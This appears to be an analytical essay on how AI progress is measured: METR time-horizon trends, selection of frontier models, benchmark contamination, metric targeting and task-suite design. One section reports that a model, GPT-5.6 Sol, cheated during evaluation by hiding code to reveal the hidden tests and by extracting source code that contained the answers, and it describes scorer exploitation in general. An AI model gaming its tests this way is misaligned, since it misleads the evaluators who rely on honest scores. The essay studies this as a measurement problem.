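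METR thinks that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration but that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If a new training method doubled Anthropic's pace, its trend should now be a steeper straight line, as OpenAI's was. If instead better models are speeding up the research that produces the next ones, the trend should keep getting steeper. A year of data is too little to distinguish a steeper line from a curve. For now, the scores are much stronger evidence of a real acceleration at Anthropic than of the figure of 1.9 or any particular cause.

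### When the frontier is the right thing to measure

For many questions, the best model is the one that matters. If people want to know when AI could first help an attacker break into a power grid, the average model's ability is almost irrelevant. A running maximum, which can't fall, is also appropriate here because a developer that has built a dangerous model can usually run it again.

One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy depends on how fast the frontier advances. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but saw only the public report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold,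 and Rodriguez reports that the company says in its latest filing that it has done so.

The test scores alone aren't enough to settle this, because the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 extends well to either side of two. The policy also compares the new rate with the fastest earlier one, while METR compared it with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. Picking the fastest of several earlier periods also selects a maximum, which tends to overstate the old rate, so the same progress would give a smaller multiple.

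Someone choosing a model on a budget, or studying how AI affects ordinary companies, needs to know about typical models. A frontier chart, even an accurate one, doesn't show how those models perform.

### Checking a frontier trend

One check is to fit a line to all the models and compare its slope with the frontier's. If both rise at the same rate, the growing number of models can't be causing the trend. If only the frontier rises, either the best developers are improving faster than the others or the top score is rising because there are more attempts.

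Plotting a fixed quantile, such as the score that only the top 10% of each half-year's models exceed, helps separate these possibilities. In the exponential example above, that score stays 1.3 standard deviations above the average however many models there are, while the best score climbs from 1.9 to 5.4. A quantile can also mislead, because many new small, cheap models would pull it down even if every developer's flagship improved, so it is best to compare models of a similar size or price.

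Following one developer's successive models avoids both the changing number of models and the bends that appear when a different developer takes the lead. The chart must include every model in the series, even those that did worse than their predecessors. The analyst also has to decide what counts as the same series. One of dprkay's charts shows only Anthropic's Opus models, and another shows the company's largest family at each date, which switches from Opus to Mythos. If the larger family is better, the second chart will jump at the switch even if neither family has started to improve faster.

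None of these checks corrects for luck in the record holder's score. The most direct way to do that is to retest the record holder on new tasks of the same kind. If record holders score 3 points lower on average when retested, the published frontier is about 3 points too high. This could distort the slope only if the drop has grown or shrunk over time.

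## How does targeting a headline metric change its trend?

Metric targeting, developers' effort to raise a particular score, usually changes the models themselves, whereas plotting only the best models does not. The effect of targeting on the trend depends on how developers raise the score.

### Four routes from effort to score

| Route | Does the tested skill improve? | Usual effect on the trend |
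|---|---|---|
| Training on similar tasks | Yes | Steeper while the extra training adds more each year, then back to the old slope |
| Contamination | Little or not at all | Steeper if more of the test leaks each year, flatter if the leaked share stays constant |
| Exploiting the scorer | No | A sudden jump, then a drop when testers close the loophole |
| Timing releases or shifting effort | Only if effort shifts | Smoother, until the developer runs out of reserves |

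Suppose general progress alone would double the time horizon of a developer's models every six months. The developer then starts training on tasks like METR's, which adds one extra doubling in the first year, half a doubling in the second and a quarter in the third. The measured doubling time falls to 4 months in the first year, then lengthens to 4.8 and 5.3. An analyst would see an acceleration followed by a slowdown, although the pace of general progress never changed. To keep the doubling time at 4 months, the developer would have to add one extra doubling every year.

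Contamination works differently, because a model that remembers an answer passes the task however weak it is. If P is its chance of solving a task it hasn't seen, and it remembers a share c of the test, then

measured score = P + c × (1 − P)

With 20% of the test leaked, a model that would otherwise score 20% scores 36%, and a later one that would otherwise score 80% scores 84%. The weaker model's score rises more, so a constant leak makes progress look slower. In the units of ability from the first section, the measured gain is about 20% smaller than the real one. If the leak affected only the later model, the measured gain would be about 10% too large.

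A model exploits the scorer when it gets a pass without doing the task, for example by finding the hidden tests and writing code that satisfies only those. One trick may work on many tasks, so scores can jump from one model to the next. Once testers notice, they repair the tasks or count such passes as failures, and scores may drop just as suddenly.

A developer can also make its trend smoother without making it steeper. Suppose a company expects to gain 15 points a year on a capability index, and its best internal model is 6 points ahead of that schedule. If its research slows to 9 points a year, it can stay on schedule for another year by also releasing the 6 points of progress it had held back. The public trend would then slow a year after the research did.

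Managers can smooth the trend by shifting effort to correct departures from the planned line. Suppose each new model misses its planned improvement by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the misses add up uncorrected, the tenth model will typically be about 9.5 points away from the original line. If managers add or remove people and computing power to correct half of any gap before the next model, it will typically be about 3.5 points away. The models are then as good as the chart shows, but the line is straight because of these corrections and will stay straight only while managers can find the extra resources.

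There is little evidence that AI companies time releases to fit a trend. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* points out that OpenAI has been more willing than Anthropic or Google to release models that spend a long time on each answer. Such policies change where the points fall on a chart, but a company can adopt them because of cost or safety.

### Moore's law as a target

The best-known trend to become a target is Moore's law. In 1965, Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year. Ten years later he lowered the expected pace to about every two years. From the 1990s, the American semiconductor industry and then an international group published roadmaps of what future generations of chips would require, as much as 15 years ahead. Chipmakers and their suppliers could therefore plan for the same dates. A company that fell behind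 the roadmap had reason to spend more, since its competitors were working to the same schedule.

The roadmaps helped keep the trend regular, but the growth was real, since the chips did contain the extra components. Component counts did become a less reliable guide to other benefits. Clock speeds largely stopped rising in the mid-2000s, while component counts continued to grow. Chip generations also still have names like "7 nanometer", which no longer give the size of any particular part of the chip.

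The comparison with AI fails in several ways. A chipmaker can raise the number of components per chip only by fitting more components on it, whereas a model can get a higher score by memorizing answers or exploiting flaws in the scoring. AI developers also have no shared public roadmap for reaching a given time horizon, and they keep many of their plans secret.

METR introduced its time-horizon chart in 2025 and tested older models retrospectively, so developers could not have targeted this metric when they built the models of 2019 to 2024. They were already trying to make their models better at coding, which may have affected the slope. But a deliberate effort to stay on METR's line can explain only the most recent part of the trend, which is also the part people cite as evidence of acceleration.

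### Looking for memorized and rehearsed answers

The simplest check for contamination is to write a new test that matches the old one. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this with GSM1k, more than a thousand new problems designed to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models did about equally well on both sets. Contamination therefore distorted comparisons between developers more than the trend among leading models, at least on that benchmark and for the models tested, which are now old.

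A matched test can detect only fairly large effects. If each set has 1,000 problems and a model scores about 80%, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of 1.8 points. The new problems must also be as hard as the old ones. This is difficult to guarantee for research mathematics, as the uneven results on FrontierMath's two groups of private problems suggest.

New competition problems provide a more recent version of the test. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, examined scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for high-school students. Models released before 6 February 2025 couldn't have trained on its problems, but later ones could. Zhang and colleagues used each model's score on MATH-500 to predict its AIME score, and asked whether the later models did better than predicted. If both scores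 follow S-curves in training compute, their transformed values lie on a straight line, which gives

ln(y / (1 − y)) = α + β × ln(m / (1 − m)) + γ × later + error

Here y is the AIME score, m is the MATH-500 score, and "later" is 1 for models released after the competition and 0 for the others. Contamination would make γ positive. Across 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

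This is weak evidence against a large effect, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there could still be a modest one. MATH-500 is also older than every model in the sample, so all of them could have trained on it. If the later models trained on it more, the formula would predict AIME scores that were too high for them, which could hide contamination on AIME.

None of these checks detects training on similar tasks, because a model trained on one kind of problem will also do well on new problems of that kind. To correct for this, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence*, gave old and new models the same extra training on relevant tasks before testing them. The advantage of newer models over older ones with the same training compute then largely disappeared, which means much of that apparent progress had come from task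 training that the older models lacked.

Suppose an old model scores 40% and a new one 50%, and researchers then give both the same practice. If both now score 58%, preparation explains the whole difference. If the old model scores 52% and the new one 58%, preparation can't explain the remaining 6-point lead. The method requires retraining the models, so outsiders can seldom apply it to commercial frontier models. It also provides little evidence about gains from larger training runs, because it compares models at equal compute.

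Zhang and colleagues' main analysis suggests that the hardest level of the MATH benchmark is a cause for concern. They used about 5,000 existing results and tested more than 2,000 further models with publicly available weights. For each amount of training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, then checked whether this boundary held for the next period's models. On four of the six benchmarks it did, and the share of models below it was off by no more than 2 percentage points. On the hardest level of MATH, the boundary kept rising. For models with 13 billion parameters, it rose from an estimated 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in the data, compared with 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

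Either better training methods or heavier practice on mathematics could produce this difference. But if developers had been increasingly preparing for every benchmark, we would expect all six boundaries to rise at constant compute.

Further training in following instructions or solving tasks may also make scaling look smoother. Zhang and colleagues often found that larger base models, which lack this training, scored below smaller ones. After such training, the boundary rose much more consistently with compute. Part of this difference is statistical, because a boundary estimated from many models is necessarily smoother than the scores of individual ones.

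### METR's tasks of one to four hours

Critics of METR's time-horizon chart argue that developers could easily target the metric in the range that mattered most. During 2025, the leading models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours, and the original task suite had only 14 tasks of that length. A public appendix described the topics of the tasks in the main collection. Many were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, and OpenAI had openly set out to improve its coding models' skills in both areas. A developer could commission similar exercises and train on them, or raise its score by accident while improving the same skills for its customers.

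If 14 tasks were evenly spaced over the two doublings from one hour to four, there would be seven per doubling. Each extra task solved would then lengthen the horizon by about 10%, which is 28 days of progress at METR's doubling time of 196 days. Three extra tasks would add nearly three months. METR's fitting method doesn't weight tasks this evenly, and a success on a very long task can count for more.

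The chart can also understate a model's ability if its developer avoids training a skill that the tasks test. There were only about six tasks of two to four hours, mostly cybersecurity contests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed none of them. Critics suspect that Anthropic had been cautious about training models in a skill that attackers could use. If so, the chart understated what the model could do in ordinary software work.

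Defenders of the chart reply that the long-run trend doesn't depend on those 14 tasks, because it covers six years and researchers have found exponential trends on other collections of tasks. Critics also claim that the fitting method makes the trend almost inevitable. Defenders answer that solving one more task keeps a model on the line only if it happens at the right time.

These replies are convincing about the long-run slope but much less so about recent changes in it. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, so targeting could add months of apparent progress that no one could detect from the chart. However, the critics have shown only that developers had the opportunity to target the metric. METR's comparison of its private and public tasks tests more directly whether they did.

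### Three time horizons for one model

Exploiting the scorer became a serious problem for METR's chart in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would be scored on. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

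| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The lowest and highest estimates are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about two and a half years of progress at 196 days per doubling. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks and cheats on five, solves two honestly and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the tester drops those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. None of these rates clearly measures its real ability. The model might have been able to solve the tasks honestly, so counting cheating as failure can underestimate its ability. Dropping the attempts assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the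 others. In METR's evaluation, dropping them also left no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this gives GPT-5.6 Sol a result close to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was also very wide, from 5 to 66 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, and adds that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

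METR still judged that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend. That is reasonable for a safety assessment, which has to use whatever evidence exists. But it would be circular to use the trend to choose 11.3 hours and then plot that point as further support for the trend.

### Comparing benchmarks with work inside AI companies

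Work that nobody designed as a test can show whether targeted scores carry over to other tasks. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their researchers give to AI agents. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Time horizons estimated from Epoch index scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict.

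The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two groups of longer tasks. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates from an S-curve drawn through those two rates, with each group placed at its midpoint on a log scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
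| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

This supports Naam's figure for OpenAI, although he reached it by adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. But the same data also suggest that agents improved a great deal on long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace of the benchmarks, while the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double.

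The 80% horizon is also sensitive to small changes in the results, because it lies far from both groups of tasks. If October's success rate on the longest tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and its doubling time under eight months, while the 50% horizon would barely have changed.

Some of the gap with the benchmarks comes from the benchmark figure itself. Thirty-three times OpenAI's 16 minutes is nearly nine hours, but that number was converted from an index score. By Naam's account, the 80% horizon METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 was four hours, or 15 times OpenAI's figure.

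The human times differ too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for someone with little or no prior context, such as a new hire or a freelancer. An expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast, according to Naam. If OpenAI's estimates reflect its own researchers' times, a tenfold correction would reduce the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps to about threefold and fourfold.

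Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. An agent may fail at real work because a researcher left out an important detail, but that doesn't show it would have failed METR's version of the same task.

OpenAI's measurements also have weaknesses. In the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judges whether a task succeeded, and tasks are grouped by an estimate of how long a human would have taken. If those estimates were all twice the true times, the horizon would be twice as long as it should be. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could shift the success rate in either direction. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that edition involved human intervention, whereas the headline figures in November are for tasks that agents completed on their own.

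Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The effect could be large, because agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If monitoring rose from 10% to 40% of a mix of these two kinds of task, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% even if agents got no better at either. If researchers instead delegated harder work as they came to trust their agents, the trend would understate improvement. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives further success rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research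 infrastructure. Tracking each kind of work separately would remove much of this bias.

Google's evidence is more limited because Naam had a chart for only one period, which can't show a trend. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research in its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), though it says some parts of the work are becoming automated. That fits Naam's view that benchmark horizons exaggerate what agents can do in a real research job, but it doesn't test the nine-minute figure.

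Together, the differences in human times and task definition could plausibly explain most of the gap in level. They can't explain a gap in growth unless the differences are also growing. Naam's stronger claim is therefore that the gap is widening, but for now it depends on a few months of data and on the choice of an 80% success threshold.

### When targeting raises real ability

A measure can still be good after it becomes a target. If a company wants a model to fix software bugs and trains it on thousands of them, a higher score on new bugs is the improvement the company wanted. The common summary of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, is therefore too strong.

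OpenAI's researchers seem to find heavily trained coding agents useful. In an internal survey reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a 2024 model. They were judging their own company's product, and the survey doesn't measure how much research they get done. Still, their answers suggest that years of targeted training have improved more than scores.

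The useful question is how much of the gain carries over to tasks that developers didn't train for. Define the transfer ratio as

r = gain in ability on related, untargeted tasks / gain in ability on targeted tasks

Suppose r is the gain on the wider set of tasks divided by the gain on the targeted tasks, with both gains measured in doublings of the time horizon. An r of 1 means both improve equally, and an r of 0 means only the targeted tasks improve. If the horizon doubles every T months on the targeted tasks, it doubles every T/r months on the wider set. For example, if r is 0.6, a six-month doubling time on the targeted tasks corresponds to ten months on the wider set.

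The targeted line is equally straight whatever r is, so readers can't tell from its straightness how much transfers or whether r has changed. If r fell from 0.9 to 0.5 while the targeted horizon kept doubling every six months, the doubling time for the wider set would lengthen from under seven months to twelve, but the headline chart would look the same.

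## Is the time-horizon trend built into the choice of tasks?

METR's own choices could shape its chart even if no developer had trained for its tasks. METR decides which tasks to include, how long they should be and what curve to fit to the results. Its task suite converts ordinary gains in accuracy into doublings and hides sudden jumps on individual tasks, so some critics think METR's choices make steady doubling almost inevitable. But whether the line is straight or bent depends on when the gains arrive, which the suite doesn't determine.

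### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR's method, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes in detail, has five steps.

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length t is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate if METR has no usable timing.
2. The AI model attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
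3. A program fits the model's chance of success to task length with the formula P = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).
4. The fitted value of h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives σ(0), which is one half.
5. Analysts fit a straight line to ln h against the models' release dates. If the slope is b per day, the doubling time is ln 2 / b. The original study found 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

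The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and β is 0.86, the formula gives it a 77% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 23% chance on a four-hour one. Its 80% horizon is 60 × (1/4)^(1/β), or 12 minutes. That is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical of the original study, where 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

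This is the first section's formula for test scores, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. The Epoch index estimates difficulty from many models' scores, but METR bases it on how long tasks take humans. So METR can compute one model's horizon without using any other model's results, and errors don't build up from one benchmark to the next as they can in the Epoch index.

### Where the tasks come from

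The tasks come from three collections. The table combines the original study's descriptions with the 2026 task counts in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

| Collection | Tasks in 2025 | Tasks in 2026 | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST (software, machine learning and security) | 97 | 157 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a program that converts data from one format to another |
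| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 7 | 5 | 8 hours | Repair a language model with scrambled internal data |

METR wrote the SWAA tasks to extend the chart back to earlier models. It had first measured models from 2023 and 2024 on HCAST and RE-Bench, but GPT-3 couldn't solve any of those tasks, so METR needed tasks that took people only a few seconds.

Choosing tasks to suit particular models could easily bias the early points, and METR took some care to avoid this. It wrote 71 short tasks for the SWAA set without seeing how any AI model did on them, then dropped five that more than one person had failed. METR also fitted the trend for models from 2023 to 2025 without the SWAA tasks and got a doubling time of 172 days, which agrees with the 207 days for the whole period within the margin of error. The short tasks therefore probably didn't create the early trend, although the margin of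 error was wide.

There is still a gap between the collections. Most SWAA tasks take 2 to 15 seconds, and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. The gap covers four doublings, or more than two years of the original trend. GPT-3.5 solved 95% of the SWAA tasks and 1% of the HCAST tasks, so its horizon lies somewhere in between, where METR had few tasks to test it on. GPT-3.5's position on the chart therefore depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

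### How accuracy becomes a time horizon

Suppose a suite has the same number of tasks in every doubling of length, from one second to 16 hours. Sixteen hours is 57,600 seconds, so the suite covers log₂ 57,600, or about 15.8, doublings.

A model with horizon h will fail some tasks shorter than h and solve some longer ones. The fitted curve is symmetric on a log scale, so away from the ends of the suite these cancel out. The model's accuracy is then about the same as the share of tasks shorter than h:

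accuracy ≈ log₂(h in seconds) / 15.8

Turning this around gives

h ≈ 2^(15.8 × accuracy) seconds

Each doubling of the horizon raises accuracy by 1/15.8 of the suite, or 6.3 percentage points. A horizon that doubles every seven months doubles 1.71 times a year, so on this suite a seven-month doubling time is the same finding as a rise in accuracy of 10.8 points a year.

The tasks in METR's actual suite are less evenly spaced, but the formula works surprisingly well on them. The original study reports each model's success rate on each collection. In the table below, overall accuracy weights every task equally, and the third column shows the formula's result using only that accuracy.

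| Model | Overall accuracy | Horizon from accuracy alone | METR's original estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 16% | 5.5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 51% | 4.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 7 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 65% | 21 minutes | 29 minutes |
| o1 | 70% | 36 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72% | 45 minutes | 56 minutes |

From GPT-4 onwards, the formula comes within 30% of METR's estimates without using any information about which tasks a model solved. It also gives almost the same growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 3.3 doublings compared with METR's 3.4. The match is partly luck, since assuming that the suite runs to 30 hours would give o1 a horizon of 55 minutes. The formula does badly on GPT-2 partly because GPT-2's horizon is so close to the short end of the suite. Its successes on tasks longer than its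 horizon raise its accuracy, and the suite has hardly any shorter tasks where failures could offset them.

### Why the chart has lasted so long

The suite's range also limits how long a trend can continue before models reach the top score. A suite of tasks from 30 minutes to eight hours covers only four doublings, so each doubling adds 25 points to the score. If horizons double every four months, models will cover that range in 16 months. At the same pace, they would need more than five years to cover the suite that starts at one second.

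Real success curves are more gradual than this. With β at 0.86, a model with a 30-minute horizon would already solve about 25% of the narrow suite, and a model with an eight-hour horizon would solve about 75%. An analyst would see accuracy triple in 16 months and then level off, as on the short-lived benchmarks discussed earlier. On the wide suite, the same progress would look like part of a long straight line.

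Even the wide suite has run out of room. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged version as nearly saturated.

### How averaging hides jumps

A model's success on a single task often changes abruptly. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole suite. 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if only task length mattered and attempts were independent.

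The jumps mostly disappear in the average. Each task in a suite of 228 accounts for 0.44 percentage points of accuracy. In the evenly spaced example, a model that suddenly masters one task raises its time horizon by 0.07 doublings, or about two weeks of progress if the horizon doubles every seven months.

Psychologists found a similar problem in studies of how people improve with practice. Averaged over many people, errors often fall along a smooth power law, but this can happen even if no individual follows one. Suppose each person's errors fall exponentially, so that a share exp(−rt) remains after practice time t, and learning rates r differ between people. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the average share remaining is

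1 / (1 + t)

This is a power law in 1 + t, even though every individual curve is exponential. At t = 9, the group still makes 10% of its original errors, while a person with the average learning rate makes about 0.01% of theirs. A curve fitted to the group therefore doesn't describe how individual people learn.

A smooth time-horizon trend mainly shows that models master different tasks at different times. It is not evidence that they learn each task gradually, so a forecaster who cares about one task, such as breaking into a certain kind of computer system, can't assume that success on it will rise as smoothly as the trend.

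But a jump that affects many tasks at once would still show in the average. If a new model solved 20 more of the 228 tasks than its predecessor, its accuracy would rise by 8.8 percentage points and its horizon by 1.4 doublings, or nearly ten months of progress.

Something like this happened on a smaller scale with Claude Opus 4.6. Its success rate on one RE-Bench task was 100%, up from 0% for Opus 4.5, and it improved by 50 to 75 percentage points on three others. When METR left out all the public tasks, which include the five from RE-Bench, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and the model was also unusually good at similar optimization problems elsewhere. The jump may therefore have been a real improvement in one kind of work, but a few related tasks gave that improvement a large effect on the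 overall time horizon.

### Is steady doubling almost a tautology?

In December 2025, one critic argued that METR's method produces the trend almost automatically. On a log scale, each extra task solved raises the horizon by a similar percentage. METR also tends to add models to the chart when it expects them to advance the frontier, and developers train for the skills it tests. The critic reasoned that if each new model solves a few more tasks than the last, the points will fall along a straight line on that scale. To support this, the critic fixed the slope of the success curve, β, at 0.7, estimated horizons from overall accuracy alone and recovered a similar exponential trend.

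The demonstration is sound, and the table of estimated horizons above shows the same thing. It means a time horizon contains little information beyond accuracy and task lengths. But the trend didn't have to be straight, because accuracy could have risen at any speed. The next table shows three possible histories on the evenly spaced suite. In each, accuracy rises from 30% to 73% in four years, and the horizon grows from 27 seconds to 50 minutes.

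| Yearly gains in accuracy | Doubling time in each year |
|---|---|
| 10.75 points every year | 7 months every year |
| 20, 12, 7 and 4 points | 3.8, 6.3, 11 and 19 months |
| 4, 7, 12 and 20 points | 19, 11, 6.3 and 3.8 months |

In all three histories, each model solves more tasks than the one before, but only the first history gives a straight line. As one commenter replied to the critic, the shape of the trend depends on when models solve the extra tasks.

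The choice of curve doesn't explain the exponential trend either. A METR researcher replaced the S-curve with a straight line relating success to the logarithm of task length, and horizons still grew exponentially. Any reasonable curve puts the 50% point near the middle of the range of task lengths where a model goes from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing.

A stronger objection is that METR chose to space its task lengths by ratios, which makes the horizon grow exponentially if accuracy rises steadily. If task lengths were instead spaced evenly from almost zero to 16 hours, an accuracy gain of 10.8 points a year would make the horizon grow linearly, by about 1.7 hours a year.

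But there is no reason to expect accuracy to rise steadily on every suite. The table below takes METR's horizons as given and assumes, for simplicity, that a model solves every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. The first three horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), before its correction.

| Model | Horizon | Accuracy with equal numbers of tasks per doubling | Accuracy with equal numbers of tasks per hour |
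|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 49% | 0.4% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 hours | 81% | 13% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 86% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 97% | 75% |

If task lengths had been spaced evenly in hours, accuracy would have risen by only 13 points in the first two years and by 62 in the following ten months. The horizons would be the same if success depends on task length as the formula assumes, though GPT-4's would be very hard to measure. The roughly steady gains on the log-spaced suite therefore reflect how the models improved, even though METR chose the spacing.

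A METR researcher also gives a reason for measuring task length in ratios. A large task often consists of several smaller ones, which in turn consist of several smaller ones, so each added level of complexity multiplies the time the task takes. This is plausible for software, but it doesn't mean that doubling the horizon doubles a model's usefulness. The researcher guesses that doubling the horizon might speed up a person's work on much longer tasks by a factor of only about 1.2, partly because the remaining mistakes are harder to fix.

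The trend may also be steady for a reason outside the task suite, since steady growth in training resources could produce steady growth in accuracy. According to the original study, the computing power used to train leading models doubled every six to ten months, close to the doubling time of the horizon. However, similar growth rates don't prove that one trend caused the other.

### When longer tasks aren't harder

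The choice of tasks can build in a slope if difficulty rises with length at the wrong rate. Suppose models improve fast enough to double their horizon every seven months on a representative set of tasks. If the suite's authors happen to pick relatively easy long tasks, a tenfold increase in length might bring only the difficulty of a normal fivefold increase. Models will then move through the lengths faster, and the measured doubling time will be

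7 × ln 5 / ln 10 ≈ 4.9 months

Wrong time labels have the same effect. When METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, using the benchmark's own estimates of human time, the horizon grew by 5.9 doublings between Claude 3 Opus and o1, compared with 2.6 on METR's own tasks. METR suspected the labels and timed people on a few of the tasks. Four tasks labeled as taking under 15 minutes took about 33 minutes on average, but METR's calculation had assumed 3.9 minutes. Two tasks labeled as taking one to four hours took about 2.2 hours, close to the assumed two.

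These two groups are 4.9 doublings apart according to the labels, but only two according to the measured times. A model that advanced from one group to the other would therefore appear to improve about two and a half times as fast under the labels as under the measured times. Six tasks are too few to correct the whole benchmark, but they show how errors in the labels of a suite's shortest tasks can make the trend much steeper.

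A similar error could affect METR's own suite if stronger people tended to attempt the harder tasks, because the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. ErnestScribbler says this bias could change the doubling time but can't be tested without more data from METR.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis object to using human time as a measure of difficulty at all. People take longer to count the words in a passage if it is longer or in an unfamiliar script, but that may have little to do with how hard the task is for an AI. They suggest that GPT-4 could have a horizon of 30 seconds on one reasonable set of tasks and 20 minutes on another, a difference of 5.3 doublings, or about three years of progress. However, they didn't build the two sets, and the slope wouldn't change if every model's horizon moved by the same factor.

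One of METR's experiments supports their concern about individual tasks. METR took a task of finding a fact in a collection of documents, replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones, and removed the report's name from the question. The human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes. METR's formula, with β at 0.86, would predict that o1's success rate would fall from 34% to about 21%, but it rose to 50%. With the original wording, o1 often searched for the "AR report", couldn't find it because the file was called the "ARA report", and guessed. The new wording made it search more broadly.

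Human time predicts success much better across the whole suite. Averaged over models, success falls by about 7 points with each doubling of task length, and length explains 83% of the variation (an R² of 0.83). A reader who used an AI model to rerun the analysis without the SWAA tasks got almost the same slope, but an R² of only 0.51. Some drop is expected, because length explains less of the variation in success when tasks vary less in length. The suite's wide range of lengths therefore makes human time look like a more precise predictor than it is among tasks that take minutes or hours.

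### Ability and human time between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They replaced METR's straight-line assumption with a flexible curve f, shared by all 26 AI models:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability. METR's method assumes that f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian required only that f be smooth and never fall, and a fuller version of their method also estimated a separate difficulty for each of the 228 tasks. They tested the curves by predicting results on groups of related tasks left out of the fit. The curves did better than a straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

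Those models were the most affected by the flat stretch described in the first section. METR's recordings of people at work suggest a possible reason for the flat stretch. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so differences in human time between these tasks may have little to do with how hard the work is.

The flat stretch, from 2 to 30 minutes, spans 3.9 doublings, or about 27 months at the seven-month pace. If difficulty rises only a quarter as fast there as elsewhere, steadily improving models would cross it in about seven months. The true time horizon would then rise much faster in that range than on either side.

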